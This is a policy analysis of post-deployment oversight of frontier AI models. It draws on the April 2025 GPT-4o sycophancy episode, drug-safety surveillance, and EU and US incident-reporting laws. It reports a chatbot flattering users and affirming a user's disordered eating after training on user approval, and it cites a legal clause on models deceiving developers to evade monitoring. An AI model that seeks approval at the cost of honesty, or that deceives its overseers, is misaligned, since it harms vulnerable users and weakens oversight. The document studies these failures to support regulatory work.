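# What regulators need in staff, access and incident data to oversee frontier AI models after deployment

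## What a regulator must be able to do once a model is in use

Public bodies in the European Union and some US states have begun to oversee advanced AI models after companies release them. Drug regulators do similar work with medicines already on sale, and bank supervisors with operating banks. Nobody could fully establish the effects of these models, medicines or banks before people began using them.

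EU law calls these models *general-purpose AI models*. The European Commission, in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), describes them as models that can perform many different tasks and fit into a wide range of tools and services. American researchers often call them "foundation models". Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, treat the two terms as equivalent and reserve *frontier model* for the most capable models of the day. The models that qualify change quickly. The report's examples from March 2025 included OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but by September 2026 the two companies were launching GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, as Kelly reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026).

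The *provider* is the company that develops a model and places it on the market (called the "developer" in US state laws). Downstream providers are other firms that build their own products on the model. *Post-market surveillance* means collecting and analyzing evidence about a product's effects once it is in use. The term comes from the regulation of medicines and medical devices.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

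On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI rolled out a new version of GPT-4o, the model then behind its chatbot ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning that it gave answers that pleased users at the expense of honesty or good sense. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* retells an exchange, reported by Bloomberg, in which a user pretending to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations about hunger and got them. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

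The fault came from training. OpenAI has the model write answers, scores them with several "reward signals", and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. This update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. People sometimes prefer agreeable answers. OpenAI believes the new signal and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main signal, which had limited flattery.

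Before release, OpenAI's evaluations of the update, which are standard sets of questions and tasks, generally looked good. So did its A/B test, which gave the new version to a small group of users and compared their reactions with everyone else's. Some expert testers who chatted with the model said its behavior felt slightly off. No evaluation in the release process measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for a while. OpenAI weighed the testers' unease against the favorable results and launched the update, a decision it later called wrong.

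| Date (2025) | Inside OpenAI | Visible from outside |
|---|---|---|
| Before April 24 | Good scores, a favorable A/B test, some uneasy testers | Nothing |
| April 24–25 | Rollout | No announcement; different answers, for anyone comparing them |
| April 26–27 | Staff monitor usage and feedback, see a clear problem by Sunday, and change the model's standing instructions that night | Users' complaints; on Sunday, a post on X by chief executive Sam Altman, who admits that the model has become too sycophantic and promises fixes |
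| April 28 | Return to the earlier version begins and takes about 24 hours | Answers start to change back |
| April 29 | First public statement | An admission and a short explanation |
| May 2 | Detailed account | The testers' doubts and the missing evaluation |

A regulator that relied on public sources would have learned of GPT-4o's sycophancy at the same time as the press. Willison (2025) reports in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* that several journalists were already looking into it by April 30. The testers' doubts became public only on May 2, eight days after the rollout began, when the faulty version had already been withdrawn.

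Better access could have made those dates earlier. A regulator that put a fixed set of questions to the live model every day might have noticed the change on April 25, if some of the questions tested for flattery. A regulator with access to OpenAI's internal test file could have read the testers' remarks before launch. Neither kind of access would have guaranteed a better outcome, since OpenAI had the file and launched anyway.

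The case was also easy to detect and correct. Anybody could see the fault in ordinary conversation, users complained loudly, and the company had the means and the commercial motive to reverse course. A model that gave slightly worse advice about drug interactions might draw no complaints. Even in the OpenAI case, the size of the harm is unknown, and neither of the company's two accounts includes a count of the people harmed.

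### Why harms get past testing before release

After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI added a sycophancy evaluation to its release process, and such an evaluation might well have caught the problem. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits the UK's government testers with identifying dozens of vulnerabilities in frontier models through testing before release. But testers look for the harms they have thought of, in the version they have, and several features of general-purpose models limit how much they can find before release.

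A general-purpose model has no list of approved uses like a medicine's, and what it can do depends on how people phrase their requests, which tools they connect to it and which larger systems they place it in. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) call the existing methods for anticipating misuse immature and find that most organizations do not list misuse scenarios systematically. Use also changes over time. OpenAI wrote after the rollback that people had started using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had not seen as much a year earlier.

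The model changes too. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the year since its launch. Providers can also change a model's behavior without retraining it by editing the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation. OpenAI did this on the night of April 27 to reduce the model's flattery. Another edit could weaken a safeguard just as quickly, and a test report from the month before would then no longer describe the model in use.

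Downstream products add a further gap. A firm that builds a medical or legal assistant on someone else's model supplies its own instructions, data and tools. The firm may see a harm but be unable to tell whether the model caused it, and the provider, which could investigate the model, may never hear of the case.

Then there is scale. Suppose that a new version causes serious harm to one user in 100,000 each week. (The rate is invented for illustration.) In a one-week trial with 10,000 users, the chance of even one case is

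$$1-(1-0.00001)^{10{,}000}\approx 0.095,$$

or less than 10%. The trial would need about 300,000 users for a 95% chance of a single case. Among 500 million weekly users, the same rate produces about 5,000 cases a week. And a case in the trial group helps only if somebody recognizes it as one. A larger A/B test would probably not have saved OpenAI, because the company was measuring whether users liked the answers, and they did.

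Regulators need evidence from actual use as well as from tests, and companies hold most of it. Stanford HAI's *Adverse Event Reporting for AI* (2025) makes this its main argument for a public system that collects reports of failures and harms from developers and downstream users. Bommasani and colleagues recommend a similar system, arguing that even perfectly designed safety policies cannot prevent every substantial harm.

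### Observing, interpreting, deciding and acting

*Technical capacity* is a regulator's ability to respond to such evidence in time. It involves four steps, each of which requires a different mix of staff, access to the model and its provider, and incident data.

| Step | Staff | Access | Incident data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observing: noticing that something may be wrong | People to run routine tests and read incoming reports | Notice of updates; the live model; the provider's own usage signals | Reports from providers, downstream firms and users, with figures on how much people use the model |
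| Interpreting: working out whether the model is the cause, and how serious the harm is | Evaluation specialists, plus experts in the type of harm | Old and new versions to compare; internal test results; a record of what changed | Case details full enough to rule out other causes |
| Deciding: choosing whether the evidence justifies a response | Senior officials and lawyers who can weigh technical evidence | The provider's explanation and its planned fix | Severity and number of people affected |
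| Acting: getting the fix made and checking it | Case handlers, and engineers who can specify and test a correction | The corrected version | New reports, to see whether the harm has fallen |

Interpretation is the step outsiders most easily underrate. In the GPT-4o case, the A/B result was consistent with either a better model or a more flattering one. To suspect flattery, an analyst had to know that the company had begun training on users' approval and understand what such training tends to do. Neither a large number of complaints nor access to the model alone would have provided this knowledge.

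OpenAI itself mishandled the decision. It had a warning it could not quantify, test results that supported launching, and no rule for weighing one against the other. It has since committed to blocking launches based on qualitative signals, even when A/B tests look good. A regulator with the same evidence would face a harder decision, because it may have to defend it in court against the company that knows the model best.

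A regulator usually cannot fix a model itself. When the model runs on the provider's computers, only the provider can change it, so the regulator has to ask or order it to do so. OpenAI needed one night to change the instructions and about a day to restore the old version, so a correction can be quick once someone has decided on it. A provider cannot recall copies of an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the UK Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, describes such models as difficult to control once released.

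### Legal power and the bodies that hold it

Legal power is the authority to make a provider do something, such as hand over documents, open a model to testing or withdraw a version. A regulator can have this power without technical capacity, but it gains little from demanding test results if none of its staff can interpret them. A regulator with skilled evaluators but no legal power has no remedy if a company refuses them access to its model.

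The British government set up the UK AI Security Institute in November 2023 to test advanced models, but the institute cannot compel a provider to do anything. The parliamentary committee calls it an internationally recognized center of expertise, but adds that it is not a regulator and that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to new models or disclosure of incidents.

In September 2026 it became clear that the institute did not control when it got access to new models. Anthropic and OpenAI launched new models on September 22, and the White House had reportedly asked both companies to withhold them from the institute until US authorities had tested them. A US official told Politico, as Kelly reports, that this was standing policy for every new frontier model. Access had returned by October 12, when the institute was evaluating "the latest generation" of models, according to the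 Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), which does not name the models.

In October the British government tried to close this gap by proposing a clause in a cybersecurity bill that would let it inspect AI companies and test their systems, wherever the companies are based (Smith, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, 2026). In November the committee still listed ten gaps in the UK's framework, including no statutory access, no mandatory incident reporting and no power to halt a deployment.

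The US federal testing center, part of the Commerce Department, cannot compel providers either. It was recently renamed from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI); a September 2026 order made "Super Intelligence" the federal government's preferred term for AI, according to Compton (2026), *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*. The center tests models under voluntary agreements with developers. Its tasks, listed in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, include guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". Its capacity also looks fragile. In November the Associated Press found that it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research (ABC News,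 *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026). Still, the September episode suggests that a government can influence companies considerably without a statute if they are based in its country.

The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, has the widest formal powers of these bodies. According to OECD's *EU AI Office* (2026), it is the sole authority over providers of general-purpose models in the EU, and it can request model evaluations and impose fines. It began enforcing the rules on August 2, 2026. National authorities enforce other parts of the same law, and the Commission has warned that they can do so effectively only if member states give them adequate resources.

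California's frontier AI law, *SB 53*, requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The largest developers must also send the Office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from the internal use of their models. The law does not give the Office a right to test those models, and only the state's attorney general can sue for penalties. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) note in *Trust but Verify* that the law has already inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois.

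Under New York's RAISE Act, the Department of Financial Services, which supervises the state's banks and insurers, is due to house an office for frontier developers. Developers must report to it from January 2027. In New York too, the attorney general rather than the department takes violators to court.

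## How drug regulators find harms after approval

Medicines go on sale after trials that are too small to reveal the rarer harms, so drug regulators have had to work out over decades how to monitor products that millions of people already use.

### What a few thousand patients can show

*Safety population size and duration of exposure prior to approval* (Bouwman, Leufkens and colleagues, 2026) counts how many people had taken each of 498 new medicines before the EU approved it between 2011 and 2023. The median was 1,787 people for ordinary medicines and 333 for orphan medicines, which treat rare diseases. Across both groups, the median fell from about 1,900 in 2011 to generally below 900 from 2017 on. The international guideline, which dates from 1994, recommends at least 1,000 people for a drug meant for long-term use, with 300 of them treated for six months and 100 for a year, but gives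 no reason for those numbers. Most pivotal US trials, the ones on which approval rests, enroll fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less, according to Medical Xpress' *Safety events common for pharmaceuticals and biologics after FDA approval* (2017).

With a known risk, as in the invented chatbot trial, one can work out the chance of seeing a case. A drug trial often poses the reverse problem: none of the $n$ patients suffers a certain harm, and the risk per patient, $p$, is unknown. The highest risk still compatible with that result, at the usual 95% confidence level, is the one that leaves a 5% chance of seeing no cases:

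$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If no patient in a trial suffers a particular harm, the risk of that harm could still be as high as three divided by the number of patients. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for trials with more than 30 patients, as a check on claims that a drug is safe because no harm appeared. With no cases among 333 patients, the risk could be as high as 1 in 111. With none among 1,787, it could still be as high as 1 in 600, and if a million people took the drug, nearly 1,700 of them could suffer the harm.

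Many harms also look like ordinary illness. If 10 in every 1,000 patients would have a heart attack without the drug and 12 would have one with it, a trial of this size cannot distinguish the two extra cases from chance.

Some harms that trials miss are found after approval. *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (Downing, Shah and colleagues, 2017) covers all 222 new drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved from 2001 through 2010, with follow-up until February 2017. It counts withdrawals for safety reasons, new boxed warnings (the most prominent kind on a US label) and FDA safety communications. Of the 222 drugs, 71 (32%) had at least one such event, and the first came a median of 4.2 years after approval. Rates were about twice as high for drugs with accelerated approval, which the FDA grants on earlier evidence, and nearly four times as high for psychiatric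 drugs.

Only 3 of the 123 events were withdrawals, and most of the drugs stayed on sale with stronger warnings, so the count does not mean that a third of new drugs were unsafe. But it leaves out ordinary labeling changes, as a BMJ blog points out. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* includes new label warnings, and its share is much higher, at 36 of 52 cancer drugs approved from 2011 to 2020. Both counts also depend on the FDA noticing harms, since a harm that nobody noticed produced no warning.

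### From one patient to a new warning

In 2025, EU regulators examined whether vortioxetine, an antidepressant, can cause hallucinations. If a patient begins to hallucinate soon after starting the drug, the patient or their psychiatrist can report it to the national medicines authority or the manufacturer without having to prove that the drug was the cause. Whoever receives the report must send it to EudraVigilance, the EU's database of suspected side effects, within 15 days for serious cases and 90 days for others. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) has run the database since 2001.

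Someone must then code the report in standard terms. The psychiatrist may have written a brand name and "seeing things". A search for hallucinations will miss the case unless someone translates these into the substance's standard name and a standard term from MedDRA, an international medical dictionary. Senders do most of this coding, and EMA corrects it where necessary. EMA recoded 66,150 reports in 2025, according to its *2025 Annual Report on EudraVigilance* (2026).

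If the patient also wrote to the manufacturer, the database holds two records of one event. Software looks for likely duplicates, and EMA assessed 202,820 such pairs in 2025. When records match, EMA combines them into a master report. Follow-up reports, with a test result or news that the patient has recovered, stay attached to the original case.

The next step is screening. EMA generates statistical summaries for each substance to show which reactions stand out, monthly for some substances and every three or six months for others. In 2025 it produced 14,555 of these summaries, covering 2,799 substances. When a drug and a reaction stand out together, they become a potential *safety signal*, and a reviewer goes back to the individual cases. For vortioxetine, this means checking whether the hallucinations started after the first dose and stopped when the patient quit the drug, and whether the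 patient was taking anything else. Antidepressants of this kind can also cause serotonin syndrome, a known reaction that may itself include hallucinations. The signal that went forward concerned hallucinations without serotonin syndrome.

EMA does this work for medicines that the EU authorizes centrally, such as vortioxetine. National authorities divide 1,695 other substances among themselves. A signal that passes this stage goes to the Pharmacovigilance Risk Assessment Committee (PRAC), which consists mainly of experts from the national authorities. One of these experts, the rapporteur for the medicine, must first confirm that the committee should assess the signal. PRAC assessed the vortioxetine signal and recommended changing the product information, the official text for doctors and patients.

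| Stage, 2025 | Number |
|---|---|
| Reports on medicines in use | 1,765,581 |
| Individual cases behind those reports | 1,132,706 |
| Potential signals that EMA staff reviewed in detail | 1,201 |
| Signals that PRAC assessed | 60 (33 from EMA, 27 from national authorities) |
| Assessments that had led to new product information by the end of the year | 26 |

EMA's staff reviewed 1,201 potential signals in detail. They closed 894 without further action and sent 33, or about one in 36, to the committee. A computer can produce the list of potential signals, but somebody with medical training has to read the cases. Besides reports, the potential signals came from scientific literature (27%) and other regulators (4%). The number of reviews has dropped from 1,888 in 2020, but the count alone cannot show whether EMA's filter has improved or its reviewers have less time.

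Companies do much of the work. They sent 1.53 million of the 2025 reports, and EudraVigilance has 20,331 registered users at companies against 1,356 at national authorities. A registered user is not a full-time post, so the user counts give only a rough idea of the balance. Companies' stand-alone notices of signals have contributed very little to detection. Companies sent regulators 61 of these notices between February 2018 and December 2025. Regulators considered 13 valid, and PRAC assessed one. Companies may have raised other problems in their periodic safety reports. The EU has now dropped the requirement to send stand-alone notices.

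The American counterpart of EudraVigilance was the FDA Adverse Event Reporting System (FAERS). *Hemorrhagic risk of concomitant direct oral anticoagulants and fluoroquinolones* draws on 17.4 million FAERS reports. In March 2026 the FDA began replacing FAERS with the Adverse Event Monitoring System, a single platform for all the products it regulates, and described its old systems as outdated and fragmented. The seven old systems together cost about $37 million a year to run, according to AuntMinnie's *FDA moves to quickly replace adverse event reporters*.

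In draft guidance from 2019, the FDA told its staff to screen reports on newer drugs every week for three years after approval, according to Pink Sheet's *Postmarketing Safety* (2019). Once staff find a signal, meaning a sign of a possible safety problem, the agency can change the label, warn the public, seek further studies or set special conditions for the drug's use, according to RAPS, a professional body for regulatory specialists.

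### The proportional reporting ratio

In a database of millions of reports, every common drug appears alongside every common illness. The simplest way to find the unusual pairs is the *proportional reporting ratio* (PRR). It compares how large a share of a drug's reports mention a reaction with the share for all other drugs:

$$\text{PRR}=\frac{a/(a+b)}{c/(c+d)}$$

Here $a$ is the number of reports that mention the reaction with the drug in question, $b$ is the number of other reports on that drug, and $c$ and $d$ are the corresponding numbers for all other drugs.

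Suppose a hypothetical drug has 1,000 reports, of which 20 mention liver failure. All other drugs together have 500,000 reports, of which 2,000 mention it. The shares are 0.02 and 0.004, so the proportional reporting ratio (PRR) is 5, meaning that liver failure's share of reports is five times as large for this drug as for all other drugs combined.

A common rule of thumb flags a pair if it has at least three reports, a PRR of at least 2 and a chi-squared statistic of at least 4. The chi-squared statistic measures how far the count departs from what chance would produce. The invented drug passes easily, with a chi-squared value of roughly 60. The three-report minimum matters for drugs with few reports, where a single case can produce a very large ratio.

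The PRR depends on how the data are cleaned. If 8 of the 20 liver failures turned out to be duplicates, the drug would have 12 cases in 992 reports and the PRR would fall from 5 to 3. The PRR also depends on reports of other problems. If a television program about rashes brought in another 1,000 reports on the drug, none of which mentioned liver failure, the PRR would fall from 5 to 2.5, even though the drug's risk to the liver had not changed. A large number of reports on one product can hide signals for others in the same way, and a working group of EMA and national experts has studied whether reports related to COVID-19 did so.

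Both denominators in a PRR are numbers of reports, which leave out people who took a drug without trouble. A PRR of 5 therefore does not mean that patients on the drug are five times as likely to suffer liver failure. Twenty cases would be 1 in 500 among 10,000 users and 1 in 500,000 among 10 million, but the PRR would be 5 either way.

Even a true excess of cases may have a cause other than the drug. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* (Hammad, Davis and Afsar, 2024) gives the example of COX-2 inhibitors, a class of painkillers. Doctors are more likely to prescribe them to patients at risk of bleeding in the stomach or gut. Those patients already bleed more often, so the painkiller can appear to cause bleeding when it does not. Reviewers can use the proportional reporting ratio (PRR) to decide which cases to read first, but not as a substitute for reading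 them.

### Missing reports and missing users

Most side effects never reach a regulator. Hazell and Shakir (2006), in *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions*, gathered 37 studies from 12 countries in which researchers had searched intensively for side effects and then checked how many had reached the official reporting system. In the median study, 94% had not. Serious reactions also went mostly unreported. In general practice, the median unreported share was 95% for all reactions and 80% for the more serious ones, while in hospitals it was 95% for serious reactions.

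Regulators cannot reliably correct for this by multiplying the number of reports, because nobody knows in advance what share of cases will go unreported for a particular drug and reaction. If 94% go unreported, six reports represent 100 cases. But the middle half of the studies ranged from 82% to 98%, and over that range six reports could represent anywhere from 33 to 300 cases. The share is hard to predict partly because reporting depends on the people who do it. *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals* (García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues, 2023) starts from an earlier review that strongly linked under-reporting to health professionals' knowledge and attitudes.

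Uneven reporting distorts comparisons between drugs more than low reporting does. If doctors failed to report 94% of reactions to every drug, the drugs would still rank in the right order. But the FDA (2011) warned that reporting varies with how long a drug has been on sale, whether its label already mentions the reaction, and how much publicity the problem has had. If doctors report 1 in 20 bleeds on a new drug and 1 in 200 on an old one, the new drug will get ten times as many reports even if the two are equally dangerous and equally widely used.

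*Exposure data*, meaning figures on how many people use a product and for how long, are fairly easy to get for medicines. For example, the FDA knew from commercial prescription data that about 371,000 Americans had filled prescriptions for the blood thinner dabigatran by August 2011. But dividing the number of reports by the number of users does not give the risk, because the number of reports does not match the number of cases. The FDA says that nobody can calculate from FAERS how often a side effect occurs. To calculate that, a regulator needs a source that records users and harms together, whether or not anyone suspected that the drug caused the harm.

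### Dabigatran and the search in health records

Regulators can search for harms in insurance records, which show who received a drug and who later went to the hospital because insurers receive claims for both. This is a form of *active surveillance*, in which the regulator looks for cases instead of waiting for reports. In 2007, after the withdrawal of the painkiller Vioxx, Congress told the FDA to build a national system of this kind, and the agency launched the Sentinel Initiative the following year, according to *Annotation analysis for testing drug safety signals using unstructured clinical notes*.

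For each question, the FDA specifies the drugs, the diagnoses and the period. Sentinel then sends the same program to organizations that hold health data, which run it on their own records and return the results. One query went to 15 of these organizations in June 2014, according to the Sentinel Initiative.

The query concerned dabigatran, which had been an early test for the system. The FDA approved the drug in October 2010 to prevent strokes in people with atrial fibrillation, a common heart rhythm disorder. The usual treatment was warfarin, a blood thinner more than 50 years old. Both drugs can cause serious bleeding, and in the 18,000-patient approval trial, major bleeding was about equally common with either. During 2011, the FDA received more safety reports about dabigatran than about any other drug, according to an analysis on a blog of the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM).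 Many described serious or fatal bleeding, and the rate of reports was higher than for warfarin, as the FDA officials Ross Southworth, Reichman and Unger (2013) wrote in *Dabigatran and Postmarketing Reports of Bleeding*.

The agency suspected that doctors were reporting bleeds on the new drug, dabigatran, but not reporting bleeds on warfarin because they expected them. The FDA (2012) used Mini-Sentinel, the pilot version of the system, to compare patients with atrial fibrillation who had just started one of the two drugs. It excluded anyone who had taken a blood thinner, or had a bleed in the gut or brain, in the previous six months. Including only new users avoided comparing people starting dabigatran with people who had tolerated warfarin for years. The FDA then counted hospital diagnoses of gut and brain bleeds through the end of 2011. Combined, these bleeds were 1.8 to 2.6 times as frequent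 among the warfarin patients as among the dabigatran patients.

The FDA concluded that bleeding rates did not appear to be higher with dabigatran. Its officials later called the case "a salient example of stimulated reporting" (quoted in Journal Watch, 2013).

But the Mini-Sentinel figures were not adjusted for differences in age or other illnesses between the two groups of patients, as the FDA acknowledged when it published them. If doctors gave the new drug to younger and healthier people first, it would look safer than it was. The approval trial also gave reason for doubt. Major bleeding overall had been similar, but bleeding in the gut had been significantly more frequent at the 150 mg dose, as *A new era of stroke prevention in atrial fibrillation* notes. A later pooled analysis of trials put the excess at 41%, according to the NHS's *A Comparison of Results of the US Food and Drug Administration's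 Mini-Sentinel*.

The FDA (2014) therefore carried out a larger study with records from Medicare, the federal insurance program for older Americans. It covered more than 134,000 patients aged 65 or over, matched dabigatran users with warfarin users and adjusted for many differences between the two groups. This time dabigatran was associated with more bleeding in the gut and much less in the brain. I.M. Matters' *Greater bleeding risk with dabigatran than warfarin in Medicare patients* (2014) describes a separate Medicare study by Hernandez and colleagues, which found the same pattern with a larger increase in gut bleeding.

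| Evidence | Bleeding in the gut, dabigatran against warfarin | Bleeding in the brain, dabigatran against warfarin |
|---|---|---|
| Mini-Sentinel, unadjusted (2012) | Lower: warfarin's rate was 1.6 to 2.2 times as high | Lower: warfarin's rate was 2.1 to 3.0 times as high |
| FDA Medicare study (2014) | 28% higher | 66% lower |
| Hernandez and colleagues (2014) | 85% higher | 68% lower |

The two Medicare studies disagree about overall bleeding. Hernandez and colleagues found 30% more bleeding with dabigatran than with warfarin, while the FDA's study found no difference in hospital admissions for bleeding, according to Healio's *Studies conflict over bleeding risk with dabigatran, warfarin* (2014). So the claim that records cleared dabigatran is only partly right. The surge of reports did exaggerate the drug's danger relative to warfarin, but bleeding in the gut probably was more common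 with dabigatran, at least in older patients, and the first search of the records, the Mini-Sentinel analysis, missed it. The FDA thinks age may explain why. About a third of the 10,600 dabigatran users in that analysis were 65 or younger, and the trial had shown that the drug's extra risk to the gut grows with age.

Even the better study relied on diagnosis codes that nobody had checked against patients' medical files, and unmeasured differences between the groups may remain. The FDA left the label unchanged because the Medicare patients on dabigatran also had fewer strokes caused by clots and fewer deaths. It reached that judgment three and a half years after approving the drug. By the end of 2013, about 934,000 Americans had filled a prescription for it.

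## Incident and usage data on AI models

The FDA could check its reports about dabigatran against prescription counts and insurance records. Regulators of AI models have only begun to collect incident reports and have little data to check them against.

### Who must report, to whom and how fast

One of the two reporting duties in the EU's AI Act, set out in Article 55, applies to providers of the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act calls models *with systemic risk*. These providers must report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 55*). The Code of Practice sets the deadline in days. Providers can sign the Code to show that they comply with the Act, or show it in some other way (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025).

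According to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), a signatory to the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice has 2 days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure that its model caused or probably caused, and 15 days to report serious harm to someone's health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. The signatory must then send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days after the incident is resolved (Future of Life Institute, 2025).

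Article 73 requires incident reports for "high-risk" AI systems, meaning products for sensitive uses such as court work or access to education. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) lists early warning among the purposes of these reports. But the EU has postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, *Regulating AI Agents*, 2026). Until then, a firm that builds an admissions tool on someone else's model has no duty under Article 73 to report the tool's failures.

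California's *SB 53* and New York's RAISE Act place their reporting duties on *frontier developers*, companies that train models with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations. The final text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same definition of a *critical safety incident* as California's law. It covers four events:

- unauthorized access to a model's weights (its trained parameters), or their theft or alteration, that results in death or bodily injury;
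- harm from a catastrophic risk, such as an unsupervised cyberattack by a model, where a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

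Only the deception clause applies before anyone has suffered harm. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the state laws as covering catastrophic harms, security breaches and loss of control. The statutes are narrower, since a stolen model counts only if it injures someone.

| | EU: models with systemic risk | EU: high-risk systems | California | New York |
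|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Model providers | System providers | Frontier developers | Frontier developers |
| To whom | AI Office; national authorities as appropriate | National authorities | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
| What | Death or serious harm to health; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment | The same | Critical safety incidents | Critical safety incidents |
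| Deadline | 2 to 15 days under the Code | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or widespread infringements | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from establishing the incident or having good reason to believe in it |
| Imminent danger to life | No separate deadline | No separate deadline | 24 hours, to the police or another suitable authority | 24 hours, to the police or another suitable authority |
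| Start | August 2025; enforcement from August 2026 | December 2027 or August 2028 | January 2026 | January 1, 2027 |
| Public summary | None required | None required | Yearly from January 2027 | Yearly from January 2028 |

The high-risk deadlines come from Latham & Watkins, California's deadlines come from Counsel Stack's copy of the statute, and New York's come from the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026).

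If a man takes his own life after weeks of conversation with a chatbot, the provider may have to report it in the EU, where the definition of a reportable incident includes a death to which an AI system led "directly or indirectly". In California and New York, a single death counts only if it results from tampering with the model's weights or from loss of control, and an ordinary conversation probably doesn't involve either. OpenAI probably would not have had to report its sycophantic GPT-4o update in either state.

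The reporting deadlines also run from different points. The Code's 15 days start when the provider learns that its model was involved in an incident, which may take months of investigation. New York's 72 hours can start earlier, once the developer has facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred.

The Code requires much more detail than the state laws. Its signatories must describe the timeline, the harm, the people affected, the chain of events, the model's role in them and the root cause. The state laws require a date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short plain statement and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. Neither list includes the number of people using the model. The Commission published a reporting template for general-purpose models in November 2025, according to MLex (2025). act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU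 AI Act* explains that the Commission also expects providers to preserve evidence continuously, because logs are easily overwritten before anyone knows an incident has occurred.

New York can fine a large developer up to $1 million for a first failure to report and up to $3 million for later ones. The penalty clause refers only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, although smaller frontier developers must report too.

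### Public databases

Both states exempt incident reports from their public records laws, and California's first summary is due on January 1, 2027. Outside researchers therefore work mainly from public databases, such as the AI Incident Database and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which draw largely on news stories. Mengesha and colleagues point out that such databases capture sudden, dramatic events covered in English more often than slow or widely spread harms. The databases also miss incidents that companies find and fix privately.

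Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026), in *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, used the AI Incident Database to test whether regulatory duties leave visible evidence when AI fails. From 1,365 records, they kept 480 incidents from 2020 to 2026 involving AI of all kinds, after excluding malicious misuse, misinformation, scams and copyright disputes. They then used software to search the reports and their metadata for evidence relating to nine provisions of the AI Act, the EU's data protection law and a voluntary US risk framework. Words such as "recall" or "shutdown" counted as evidence that someone had withdrawn a system.

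In 77.1% of the incidents, the search found no evidence of the post-market monitoring that the AI Act requires. It found no evidence of a formal report in 82.9% of the incidents serious enough to need one. The system was recalled, suspended or removed in 57.5% of the incidents, mostly after the harm had occurred. Companies' own monitoring detected only 24 of the 480 incidents. Of those 24, 87.5% showed full or partial compliance with the monitoring duty, compared with 5.3% of the incidents that outsiders detected.

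These figures are weak evidence of whether companies obey the law. The study measures companies against high-risk duties that do not yet apply, and many of the incidents happened before the Act existed. News stories may also leave out confidential reports that companies did file. The comparison between internal and external detection is partly circular, because the software used the way an incident was detected as evidence of monitoring, so an incident that a company had found itself was likely to pass. Mumtaz and colleagues acknowledge that the 24 cases may come from better-run organizations and that their coding is no substitute for a legal judgment. The study is better evidence about the public record, which rarely shows what a company knew or whom it told.

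A regulator would also want data on *near misses*, events that almost caused harm. Aviation authorities routinely collect such data, but AI has no widely used equivalent, according to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026). The AI Incident Database accepts near misses, but only after someone has made them public.

### The case for adverse event reporting

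In *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, Gailmard, Spence and colleagues propose a US reporting system for AI harms much like the one Stanford HAI recommends. They argue that reports would reveal harms that testing missed, narrow the gap between what companies and regulators know about the risks, and give legislators evidence on which harms need new laws. They also argue that collecting reports would cost less than licensing or auditing every model.

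Gailmard and colleagues reviewed 21 studies of American reporting systems and compared the design of 11 systems. They recommend starting by requiring developers to report a narrow set of severe events and letting everyone else report other events voluntarily. They think a broad mandate would bring the agency too many trivial or inconsistent reports. Where another agency already has a reporting system, they would extend it, so reports of AI failures in medical devices would go to the FDA.

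They also want legal protection for companies that report promptly and honestly, unless the company was willfully negligent. They base this on the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs for the US aviation regulator. Pilots who report their own mistakes can avoid having their licenses suspended.

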